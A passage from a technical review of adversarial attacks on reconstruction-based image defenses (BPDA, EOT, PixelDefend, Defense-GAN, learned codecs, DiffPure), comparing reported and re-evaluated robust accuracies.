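As before, let r be the reconstruction, J its Jacobian and ℓ(u) the classifier's loss on an image u. The exact end-to-end gradient is J(x)ᵀ∇ℓ(r(x)). Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced, runs the real defense forwards but replaces J with the Jacobian of a differentiable substitute s:

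∇L(x) ≈ J_s(x)ᵀ ∇ℓ(r(x)).

The simplest substitute is the identity, s(x) = x, which gives

∇L(x) ≈ ∇ℓ(r(x)).

The attacker reconstructs the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the reconstruction, and applies the resulting step to the unreconstructed image. An oblivious attack instead uses ∇ℓ(x), the gradient at the unreconstructed image. Using the real defense on the forward pass matters a great deal, since an attack on PixelDefend that used a substitute for the defense on both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective.

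BPDA fails when the substitute's slopes differ too much from the defense's. The identity works for rounding because both functions have the same slope on average. But a defense can reproduce clean images perfectly and still have slopes very different from the identity's. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, identity BPDA gives the gradient (1, 3) at every point, just as the oblivious attack does. PGD therefore makes the same useless move to (ε, ε) and doesn't find the perturbation that raises the loss by 2ε.

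Training a network to imitate the defense doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt a defense that applies a random series of crops, blurs, colour changes and other transformations. They attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 16/255. These are the accuracies in percent:

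| Gradient used for the transformations | All 26 transformations | Only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| no attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| trained substitutes for most of them | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| identity | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| exact where possible, trained substitutes elsewhere | 25.2 | – |
| exact | – | 26.1 |

The trained substitutes did worse than the identity. One reason is that each output pixel of the substitute network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network could not approximate a crop that moves pixels much farther. The attack also chains several substitutes, so one bad approximation can make the whole gradient inaccurate.

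An attacker can get more useful gradients from a shortened version of the defense than from the full one. *Keep It Real* tested a defense that applies JPEG compression 50 times. At ε = 8/255, accuracy was 67.9% when PGD took gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.1% when it took them through a single round. Almost all the apparent robustness from the other 49 rounds came from hiding the gradient.

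### EOT: averaging over the randomness

Let r_ω be the reconstruction for one random draw ω. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇E[ℓ(r_ω(x))] = E[∇ℓ(r_ω(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ℓ(r_ω(x)), summed over k fresh draws.

If the reconstruction is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker computes each of the k gradients with BPDA. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used this combination against two ImageNet defenses from *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. One deletes random pixels and fills them in again, and the other rebuilds the image from patches of clean images. The earlier paper reported over 60% accuracy for its strongest defenses and attributed this partly to the attacker not knowing the random draws. The new attack reduced accuracy to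 0% at a root-mean-square perturbation of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, the smallest budget the earlier paper considered.

ME-Net, a later defense, also discards random pixels and rebuilds the image, using matrix estimation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) uses it as a case study because its designers had run a thorough adaptive evaluation and concluded that it was sound, although attacks had already broken similar defenses. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020) lists ME-Net among the defenses that suitably modified attacks have since defeated.

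An attack on a randomized defense has to sample new random values at every step. Uesato and colleagues tested a defense that randomly resizes and pads ImageNet images. An attack on 21 fixed resizing patterns left accuracy at 36% at ε = 2/255, because the perturbation was too specific to those patterns. Sampling new patterns throughout the attack reduced accuracy to about 1%.

EOT can also fail when the gradients are too noisy. Suppose one entry of the true gradient is 1, and each draw adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. A single draw has the right sign about 54% of the time. Averaging 40 draws raises this to 74%, and averaging 100 to 84%. An attacker can compensate with more draws, more steps, or momentum, which averages gradients across steps.

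Sitawarin and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. They tuned a defense with only differentiable transformations to be as robust as possible, then compared attacks on it:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| PGD with ordinary EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| their attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

Their attack averages the classifier's logits over the draws before computing a margin loss, combines several momentum terms, and gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections. All of these changes mattered. On Imagenette, accuracy was 23% when the attack used only the new momentum method and 51% when it used everything except momentum. The full attack still needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off.

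AutoAttack did badly partly because it usually stops as soon as an image is misclassified once, and a randomized defense may classify the same image correctly on the next run. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a randomized defense is robust.

An autoencoder with a noisy code poses the same estimation problem as random transformations, though these are not autoencoders themselves. Randomness may also give some real protection, since the 29.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is well above the 0% of an undefended network. An adversarially trained network reached 45.3%.

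### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

The strongest attack tried in the PixelDefend paper used FGSM perturbations computed on the classifier alone. When Uesato and colleagues repeated this attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 75%. When they attacked the complete system with SPSA, accuracy fell to 10%, close to the 9% that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reached with BPDA at the same budget.

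Both groups attacked modified versions of the original system. Uesato and colleagues used a faster, gradient-based version of the purification step, and the BPDA attack was on a version with a newer image model, PixelCNN++. Still, two very different attacks gave almost the same result, so the original 75% probably did not reflect real robustness. The true figure may be lower than 9%, since Uesato and colleagues warn that a search using more computation could find more adversarial perturbations. PixelDefend also did not improve the robustness of an adversarially trained classifier.

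Defense-GAN was harder to break. Samangouei and colleagues tried to backpropagate through its whole search, but even with no limit on perturbation size, the attack fooled the weakest model on only 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so the gradients must have been failing.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore approached the problem on MNIST in two ways. The first was to look for adversarial images that the generator G can produce itself:

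minimize ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z)) over codes z,

where ℓ is now a loss that is low when the classifier is wrong. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it doesn't vanish. The search succeeded for every image, and needed on average only 1.46 times the distortion that fools the bare classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave these images unchanged, because they already lie on the generator's surface. As with the PixelCNN detector, harmful perturbations did not have to push images away from what the model had learned.

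However, these images did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its imperfect search returns a slightly different image, which the classifier often gets right. The second approach, BPDA on the actual defense, reduced accuracy to 55%. The paper gives the budget as 0.0051 after dividing by the number of pixels, which is an ordinary ℓ2 distance of about 4.0. The 55% is only an upper bound on accuracy under attack, though it looked like substantial robustness because fooling the bare classifier took an average distance of only 1.45. The paper did not claim to have broken the defense completely.

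The gap closed in a 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017). The attack again searches the generator's codes, but it also allows for the errors in Defense-GAN's search:

maximize E[margin loss of G(z) + n] over z, subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ ≤ 4.0,

where n is random noise of a fixed length. Averaging over 100 noise samples per step favours images that stay misclassified when the defense's search lands slightly off target. This is EOT applied to noise that the attacker adds, as a stand-in for the defense's own errors.

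Accuracy fell to 3% when Defense-GAN used 20,000 search steps, as in the BPDA test. It fell to 5% with the original design of 200 steps and 10 restarts, whose reconstructions vary more from run to run. The imperfect search had accounted for almost all of the 55% accuracy. The remaining factor of 1.46 is close to the increase of about 1.4 that Carlini and Wagner measured for MagNet on MNIST.

### An autoencoder with a randomized encoder

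Bakiskan and colleagues designed an autoencoder that combines randomness with a discrete code, borrowing ideas from biological vision. For CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Cut the image into overlapping 4×4 patches and compare each patch with 500 learned patterns.
2. Keep the 50 strongest matches for each patch and set the rest to zero.
3. Drop each of the 50 with a probability of 95%, which leaves 2.5 on average.
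4. Set a remaining match to zero if it is less than three times the largest change the attacker could cause. Otherwise, keep only its sign, scaled by a fixed factor for that pattern.
5. Decode the result into an array the size of the image and classify it.
6. Average the classifier's output probabilities over ten random runs.

Step 4 guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can flip the sign of a match, but an attacker can still push matches into or out of the top 50, or across the threshold. The decoder and classifier train together on clean images, so the decoder's output does not need to look like the original image.

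These are the accuracies at ε = 8/255 under PGD, with EOT in the attacks on the randomized system:

| Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| no attack | 80.1% |
| the defended system, with the identity in place of the whole autoencoder | 79.5% |
| the defended system, with the identity in place of step 4 only | 63.7% |
| the defended system, with a smooth function in place of step 4 | 61.3% |
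| an adversarially trained classifier with no autoencoder | 57.8% |
| a related system whose decoder reproduces the image | 39.5% |

Attacks on the defended system should normally be the strongest. An attacker with full access can also train the related system and transfer perturbations from it, so accuracy against such an attacker is at most 39.5%. The direct attack therefore failed to find harmful perturbations that exist for at least 22% of the images. Even an attacker who knew nothing about the autoencoder did better than the direct attack. Both results are clear signs of gradient masking.

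Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that a decoder trained to reproduce the image better guides the attacker in disturbing the encoder, and the transferred perturbations did corrupt a larger share of patches. Such a decoder also makes the identity function a much better substitute for the whole autoencoder. When they used that substitute to attack a complete system with this kind of decoder, accuracy was 30.0% instead of 79.5%.

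The choice of attack also changes which design looks best. Removing the random dropping in step 3 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 76.6% under the direct attack but lowered it from 39.5% to 34.7% under the transfer attack. Testing with only the direct attack would have made the system seem far more robust without the randomness.

At 39.5%, the defense is slightly worse than PGD-based adversarial training, which reached 42.1% with the same classifier. On Imagenette it appeared better:

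| Defense | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized autoencoder | 79.4% | 76.0% | 72.8% | 65.5% |
| Adversarial training | 81.0% | 75.3% | 68.8% | 53.3% |

This shallow decline should be treated cautiously. The attack used 20 steps, 40 random draws and no extra restarts. On the same dataset, ordinary EOT overestimated the accuracy of Sitawarin and colleagues' defense by more than 64 points, though with a larger budget and a different design. In the conference version of their work, *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Bakiskan and colleagues cite the success of the transfer attack as a reason for more research on adaptive attacks.

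### Learned image compression

A learned image codec is an autoencoder trained to represent images with few bits. *Keep It Real* placed several codecs in front of standard ImageNet classifiers and attacked them in different ways. Hyperprior is trained mainly to keep pixel errors small. Another codec, CRDR, has a setting for realism, meaning how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural photographs. A realistic codec may lose the exact texture of a tree's leaves and invent a plausible one.

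These are the results for a ResNet-50 classifier, in percent. Clean accuracy was 78.7% with Hyperprior and 61.7% with CRDR at high realism:

| Codec | Attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | PGD on the classifier alone | 48.8 | 27.2 | 7.0 |
| | PGD through the codec | 78.8 | 78.7 | 76.9 |
| | BPDA with the identity | 10.9 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| | BPDA with a trained substitute | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
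| CRDR, high realism | PGD on the classifier alone | 59.8 | 57.4 | 52.7 |
| | PGD through the codec | 35.9 | 23.9 | 13.9 |
| | BPDA with the identity | 56.4 | 50.8 | 47.1 |
| | BPDA with a trained substitute | 47.6 | 26.6 | 8.0 |

Hyperprior's accuracy under end-to-end PGD stays almost flat as the budget grows, but the defense gives no useful protection against BPDA. Replacing the codec's gradient with random noise produced nearly the same flat curve, so the gradient gave the attack no useful information. A flat curve can therefore overstate robustness even when the attack nominally includes the whole defense.

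CRDR behaves differently. PGD through the codec works better than identity BPDA at every budget, so the codec's gradients are informative. But most of these PGD tests used only 10 steps. More steps lowered accuracy considerably, as tests on 5,000 images show:

| Codec setting and PGD steps | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High realism, 10 steps | 46.1% | 36.1% | 24.4% | 13.9% |
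| High realism, 100 steps | 37.1% | 20.8% | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| High realism, 400 steps | 36.9% | 19.2% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Low realism, 400 steps | 19.6% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

*Keep It Real* argues that realism makes the system more robust rather than just masking gradients. Realistic reconstructions avoid compression artifacts that can confuse a classifier, and the invented detail may cover up the remaining perturbation. Raising the realism setting steadily raised accuracy under attack. The loss surface was about equally rugged at the two realism settings compared, so extra masking does not seem to explain the gain. The attack also succeeds almost completely at 16/255, which suggests that its failures at smaller budgets partly reflect real robustness.

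At 16/255, BPDA with a trained substitute beat end-to-end PGD, which the paper presents as a sign of gradient masking. But BPDA used 100 steps and PGD used 10. In the paper's own results, PGD with 100 steps leaves 2.5% accuracy, lower than BPDA's 8.0%, which weakens the evidence for masking.

Realism may also help less than these results suggest. High realism raises clean accuracy from 46.1% to 62.0%, which accounts for part of its advantage. At ε = 4/255, the high-realism system keeps 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism system keeps 17%, so adjusting for clean accuracy reduces the advantage from a factor of 2.5 to 1.9. Equal ruggedness doesn't rule out masking either, because both surfaces varied about six times as much as the bare classifier's. In the 10-step tests at 8/255, gradients from a lower realism setting worked slightly better against the high-realism codec than its own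 gradients did (21.2% accuracy against 24.3%). Success at 16/255 also doesn't show that the attack finds every adversarial example at 4/255, since larger steps can cross small bumps in the surface that stop smaller steps.

The CRDR codec also failed to help when placed in front of 11 leading adversarially robust ImageNet models. It lowered every model's accuracy at every budget tested. The model that was most accurate at 4/255 dropped from 70.7% to 66.8%. *Keep It Real* suggests that compression may discard features these models rely on, or that the models may have become too specialized in uncompressed images and PGD noise.

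Realism probably provides some real protection at small budgets, but 19.2% at 4/255 is only an upper bound. The attacks on the classifier's answer all used cross-entropy loss, and those on the codecs all relied on gradients. The study also left out diffusion-based codecs, which produce the most realistic reconstructions, because attacking them at scale would have taken too much compute.

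## Do diffusion models hold up better than autoencoders?

On CIFAR-10, diffusion models hold up clearly better than ordinary autoencoders, but by much less than the first results suggested. DiffPure, the best-known diffusion defense, had a reported accuracy of 70.64% at ε = 8/255. Du, Hill and Cai measured about 42% when they attacked it using exact gradients in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026). The autoencoder of Kim and colleagues fell to 5.1% at a smaller budget of 5/255.

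### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to undo noise. During training, Gaussian noise gradually covers an image, typically over 1,000 small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise at each one. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and works backwards. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), uses only the last part of this process:

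1. Choose a time t*, for instance step 100 of 1,000.
2. Add the corresponding amount of noise to the incoming image: x_t* = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · n. Here n is standard Gaussian noise, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows.
3. Run the denoising network from t* back to 0. Each step estimates the noise, subtracts part of it and adds a little fresh noise.
4. Give the result to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.

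With the standard noise schedule, 100 steps give √a ≈ 0.95 and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is five times the largest change an attacker can make to a pixel at 8/255, so the noise should mask the perturbation. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images get closer as the noise increases.

However, the noise is larger than the perturbation only when we compare them pixel by pixel. A perturbation is a coordinated pattern across 3,072 values, with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.16 in the direction of that pattern, so the perturbation can be about ten times as large as the noise in that direction. The denoising network has to remove what the noise doesn't mask.

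### How much noise is enough?

The Gaussian example from the section on autoencoders shows that adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the image content. In a direction where natural images have a standard deviation of 0.05, the best denoiser keeps 50% of any deviation when the noise has σ = 0.05 and 9% when it has σ = 0.16, whether the deviation is a perturbation or real image content. A diffusion model replaces the lost content with a random plausible value instead of an average, which keeps the picture sharp but can change what it shows.

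*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta et al., 2026) points out that the theorem about distributions doesn't guarantee that an image returns to its own class. It illustrates this with data in two clusters, centred at −1 and 1. If the denoiser always moves a point to the nearer centre, a point that starts at 1 ends up in the wrong cluster 2% of the time with noise of σ = 0.5 and 16% with σ = 1.

*Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes defenses that try to avoid the trade-off by adding more noise and using the incoming image to guide the denoising. This guidance restores the content but can also restore the perturbation. When Nguyen and colleagues continued the guidance until the end of the denoising, accuracy under attack was close to zero.

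### Gradients through a hundred denoising steps

Kang, Song and Li, in *DiffAttack* (2023), attribute the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion defenses to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal values for every denoising step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. The attacks also require a lot of computation. An attack with 200 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples per step needs 4,000 gradients per image. If each gradient passes through 100 denoising steps, the attack needs 400,000 backward passes through the denoising network.

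Researchers have obtained gradients in three main ways:

- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, treats denoising as a continuous path and solves a second equation along it to get the gradient. It needs little memory, but numerical errors make the result differ from the gradient of the steps the defense actually took.
- The surrogate process, which Lee and Kim proposed in 2023, runs the same denoising network in fewer, longer steps and takes the gradient through this shorter run.
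- Checkpointing gives the exact gradient by repeating part of the computation.

Du and colleagues' version of checkpointing first runs the defense normally, saving only the intermediate images and the random noise. Then, working backwards from the classifier, it reloads the saved image and noise for each denoising step, recomputes that step, applies the chain rule and discards the internal values. Without the saved noise, the recomputed step would follow a different random path. In their tests, memory use stayed constant and running time about doubled, whereas ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps.

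An inexact gradient overstates robustness because PGD then increases the loss of a slightly different system, and every image on which the misdirected attack fails counts as robust. Small gradient errors can build up as the chain rule multiplies the effects of many steps. On the same 510 CIFAR-10 images, Du and colleagues measured 86.1% accuracy for DiffPure when BPDA treated the purifier as the identity, but 41.8% with exact gradients.

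Du and colleagues found an even worse case in an energy-based defense, which cleans an image with 1,500 small noisy steps towards higher probability. The original evaluation used BPDA and reported 54.9% accuracy. They retrained the model with a smooth activation function to make its gradients usable, and measured 49.8% accuracy with BPDA and 6.1% with exact gradients.

### DiffPure's accuracy, from 70.64% to about 42%

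Many groups have re-evaluated DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) traces the estimates from the original figure through Lee and Kim's to a later one of 45.83% by Li and colleagues. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports another test using Li and colleagues' attack settings.

| Evaluation | Gradients | Attack and steps | EOT samples | Accuracy |
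|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | adjoint | AutoAttack, 100 by default | 20 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | surrogate process | PGD, 200 | 20 | 46.84% |
| *DiffAttack*, 2023 | approximate, with an extra loss term | APGD, steps not given | 20 | 46.88% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | exact | PGD, apparently 200 | apparently 20 | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | exact | APGD, 100 | 20 | 42.75% |
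| Du and colleagues, 2026 | exact | PGD, 100 | 20 | 41.76% |
| Dou and colleagues, 2026 | exact | PGD, 200 | 20 | 42.20% |

Sources disagree about the second row. Nguyen and colleagues associate Lee and Kim with the surrogate process, while Liu and Wei describe Lee and Kim's attack as using full gradients.

The estimates dropped sharply in 2023, and the later ones are close together. Most of these tests use only about 500 images, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the differences among estimates from 42% to 47% may be partly due to chance. Dou and colleagues also used a larger classifier than Du and colleagues.

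The choice of attack accounts for part of the drop. When Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack on DiffPure, accuracy was 63.06%, about 16 points higher than with their PGD attack. That agrees with the earlier evidence that AutoAttack is a poor test of randomized defenses.

Exact gradients also lowered accuracy on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, with 50 PGD steps and 20 EOT samples, Du and colleagues measured 22% with a ResNet-50 classifier and 34% with a wider network, compared with the original figures of 40.9% and 44.4%. The new test used 100 images, so its uncertainty is about 4 to 5 points.

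### One run, an average of runs, or the worst run

DiffPure can classify the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so "accuracy" may mean several things. Suppose the defense gets a particular image right with probability p on each independent run. The table shows how often that image counts as correct under three rules:

| p | One run | Majority of 51 runs | Correct in all of 10 runs |
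|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 98% | almost 100% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 93% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 7% | 0.01% |

A majority vote over repeated runs helps on images that the defense usually gets right and hurts on the others. When Du and colleagues combined 50 runs, clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 93.3%, while accuracy under APGD fell from 45.7% to 42.8%. Combining runs also gave steadier results. In three repeated tests on the same 60 images, single-run accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58%, while 50-run accuracy was 55%, 57% and 58%.

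Accuracy is far lower when every run must be correct, and some evaluations require this without making it obvious. If an attack tests one random run after each of 100 PGD steps and stops at the first mistake, the defense has to be right 100 times in a row. An image classified correctly with probability p = 0.98 on each run would survive only 13% of the time, even if the perturbation had no effect. A worst-case figure therefore means little unless the evaluator applies the same rule to clean images.

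Du and colleagues warn that counting an image as broken the first time the defense fails on it overstates an attack's success. *DiffAttack* reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure. Du and colleagues reran the attack, saved its perturbed images and tested them on new runs of DiffPure. Accuracy was 55.5% with one run and 61.6% with 50.

The appropriate rule depends on the attacker. An attacker with a single attempt faces the one-run accuracy, while one who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs to succeed only once faces something closer to the worst run. A defender can average many runs, but this takes a lot of computation. Nguyen and colleagues timed DiffPure at about 4 seconds per ImageNet image on a single H100, a powerful data-centre processor, so 50 runs in sequence would take more than three minutes.

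### What the purifier does to the image

Liu and Wei found that purification generally moves an image further from the clean original, whereas Nie and colleagues had described DiffPure as recovering clean images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average ℓ2 distance from the original rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. The largest change to any pixel value rose from 0.031 to 0.316, and a standard measure of visual similarity fell. The same happened on ImageNet, with other attacks and with random noise in place of an attack.

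Most of this movement is random. Liu and Wei found that the model's own noise caused about 170 times as much variation as small changes to the input. But when they fixed the random numbers, the purifier pulled nearby inputs together, shrinking a cloud of slightly different images from an average radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The new cloud was centred on the purifier's output for the clean image with those random numbers, not on the clean image itself.

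Liu and Wei then fixed the random numbers during both the attack and the test, and accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. They conclude that most of the apparent robustness is gradient masking caused by randomness, and that only the 23.7% is genuine. A separate study by Liu and colleagues, which used the same approach, reported 16.8% accuracy.

If the defender can draw fresh random numbers each time, they do protect against a single attempt, because the attacker can't know them in advance. An attacker who knows the random numbers can always do at least as well as one who doesn't, so accuracy measured with fixed noise is a pessimistic estimate of the actual defense's accuracy. The usual measurements are optimistic because a better attack could lower them.

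Liu and Wei's attack on the randomized system also seems weak. With EOT, it left 59.3% accuracy, while Du and colleagues' exact-gradient attack left 35.5% on a similar type of diffusion model. The models and settings differ, but this suggests that a good part of the gap Liu and Wei attribute to randomness comes from the weakness of their attack.

EOT has trouble here because the best perturbation varies widely between runs. Perturbations that Liu and Wei optimized for two different sets of random numbers had a cosine similarity of only 0.08. EOT perturbations came closer to the best attack on a given run, with a similarity of 0.17. Liu and Wei describe EOT as a kind of transfer attack, since it optimizes against the average of many runs and is then tested on a single new one.

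With the random numbers fixed, the amount of shrinkage predicts robustness well. In these tests, more noise brought stronger shrinkage and higher accuracy at 8/255:

| Noise steps, out of 1,000 | Share of a small random perturbation's length that survives | Accuracy under PGD, random numbers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 42% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

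Like the linear projection, the purifier in Liu and Wei's explanation shrinks changes that point away from natural images but largely preserves changes that lie along them.

The purifier has to model what natural images look like. Du and colleagues defended a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on pictures of food. Accuracy was 82.8% on clean images but only 7.7% under PGD with EOT. A model trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures did about as well as one trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

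### Why BPDA works badly, and a cheap attack that works better

Treating the purifier as the identity function makes sense only if its output changes in roughly the same way as its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that purifiers seldom restore the original image. When it compared several purifiers on clean images, blurring and JPEG compression left the structure almost intact, while diffusion models made larger, structured changes.

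The attack results mostly fit this explanation. The attacks used a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet-style pictures, with a ResNet-50 classifier behind each purifier. BPDA with EOT succeeded on 77.6% of images with a simple averaging filter and 54.2% with JPEG, but only 15.8% with DiffPure. However, BPDA succeeded on 64.0% of images with SSNI, another diffusion defense, so distance from the identity can't be the whole explanation.

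A much cheaper approximation worked far better. The attacker has the classifier but not the purifier in front of it. They take gradients through the classifier and a different diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, run 40 steps of PGD with five EOT samples, and submit the result to the target system. These are the success rates against DiffPure:

| Attack | How it differs from plain PGD | Success against DiffPure |
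|---|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier alone | – | 6.0% |
| BPDA with EOT | treats the purifier as the identity | 15.8% |
| DiffHammer (2024) | replaces EOT's average with another way of combining runs | 47.2% |
| DiffBreak (2025) | limits perceptual difference instead of pixel changes | 53.0% |
| *DiffAttack* | adds a loss on the intermediate images | 60.0% |
| PGDTransfer (2026) | only EOT and the three-step purifier | 63.6% |

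All the attacks from DiffHammer down use the three-step purifier, so their results measure transfer to DiffPure, and the specialized attacks might do better with direct access to it. Still, 63.6% is a high success rate without that access. An attacker who has the classifier and knows that some diffusion model purifies its inputs can fool the system on most images, so keeping the purifier's weights secret offers weak protection.

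The same attack also worked against newer defenses, fooling MimicDiffusion (2024) on 80.8% of images and SSNI (2025) on 91.2%. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, list MimicDiffusion's accuracy as 52.7% on ImageNet at the same budget, under PGD with EOT and the surrogate process. The difference in test images would not explain such a large gap, because the transfer study used only images that the systems had originally classified correctly.

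### Newer defenses that report high robustness

Three defenses from 2025 and 2026 report considerably higher accuracy than DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defense | Attack | What the gradients covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | PGD, 200 steps, EOT 20 | the whole defense | 59.5% |
| AMRM-Pure, best version | PGD, 200 steps, EOT 20 | the whole defense, though one step blocks them | 62.1% |
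| Dai and colleagues, best version | PGD with EOT, settings from Lee and Kim | the diffusion model, by the surrogate process, but not the blur before it | 81.2% |

Nguyen and colleagues add so much noise that little of the image remains, then pull each denoising step towards a random point near the incoming image. They stop pulling before the end so that the model doesn't rebuild the perturbation. Their sampler needs fewer than 40 steps, which makes it practical to compute full gradients and cuts the time per ImageNet image to about one second. Theirs is the most convincing of the three evaluations, but they suggest that the extra noise helps by misleading attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model, which sounds partly like masking. They also leave attacks designed for NADD to future work. One obvious attack would average many more than 20 runs per step.

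AMRM-Pure moves the incoming image in small steps that reduce a model's reconstruction error:

x ← clip(x − λ · sign(∇L_rec(x))).

Here the defender runs PGD. Dou and colleagues use exact gradients in their attack, but the sign function is flat almost everywhere, so its exact derivative is zero. Applied literally, the chain rule then treats the defender's correction as a constant, and the gradient through each step is the same as for the identity function. Exact gradients would therefore have the same weakness as identity BPDA. Replacing the sign with a smooth function on the backward pass could help check whether the 62.1% figure holds up.

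Dai and colleagues first blur the image, then restore detail with a diffusion model built for sharpening pictures. On CIFAR-10, the blur averages each 2×2 block of pixels. They left the blur out of the gradient because their implementation clips gradients there, which makes the attack partly oblivious to the defense. A perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε on neighbouring pixels averages to zero under the blur, and an attack that ignores the blur isn't steered away from such patterns. Averaging is linear and has a simple gradient, so an attacker could easily include it. The 81.2% result is therefore weak evidence of how well the defense would hold up against an attack that includes the blur.

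*Keep It Real* makes a similar criticism of Lee and Kim, who proposed an improved defense after casting doubt on DiffPure's claims. They tested their defense with the attack that had worked on DiffPure but did not design a new attack for it, so the defense's reported accuracy of 55.8% on CIFAR-10 is also likely to be too high.

### Comparing diffusion models with autoencoders

Dou and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison, because they built AMRM-Pure around both a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, and a diffusion model with a similar structure. The classifier and attack were the same for both. These are the accuracies at 8/255:

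| Dataset | Masked autoencoder | Diffusion model | Autoencoder, fine-tuned | Diffusion model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.5% | 50.6% | 45.2% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.3% | 24.4% | 19.5% | 29.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 27.6% | 46.6% | 39.2% | 55.9% |

Fine-tuning here means training the purifier further with a classification loss. The diffusion model leads by 10 to 19 points in every comparison. All the figures may be too high because of the sign function. The autoencoder's 40.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also suspect because it would make that model far more robust than the other autoencoders that attackers have tested end to end.

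Results from separate studies suggest that diffusion models hold up better than autoencoders on CIFAR-10. DiffPure's accuracy was about 42% at 8/255, while Kim and colleagues' autoencoder had 0.6% at 10/255. DiffPure's result is close to the 44.0% that AutoAttack left for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Du and colleagues measured 70.0% accuracy for DiffPure on single runs, but Carlini and Wagner fooled MagNet on every CIFAR-10 image they tried, with an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.45.

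The advantage of diffusion models over the best autoencoders is less clear on ImageNet. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier kept 22% accuracy under exact-gradient PGD. CRDR, a realistic image codec that is also an autoencoder, kept 19.2% with the same type of classifier after 400 PGD steps. The DiffPure test used only 100 images, so that difference could easily be chance. DiffPure was more accurate on clean images, at 77% compared with about 62% for CRDR.

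Almost no study reports how a diffusion defense's accuracy changes with the ℓ∞ budget under a strong attack. Liu and Wei's shrinkage figures allow a rough estimate. If accuracy depends only on the size of the perturbation after purification, weaker shrinkage at a fixed budget should have about the same effect as a larger budget at fixed shrinkage. For a purifier with 100 noise steps and known random numbers, this gives about 35% accuracy at 7/255, 24% at 8/255, 9% at 10/255 and 1% at 15/255. The estimate ignores differences in clean accuracy and assumes that shrinkage stays constant as perturbations grow. Fresh random numbers would raise accuracy at every budget, but there is no reason to expect them to stop it from falling as the budget grows.

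## Can robust training or certification make a reconstruction defense hold?

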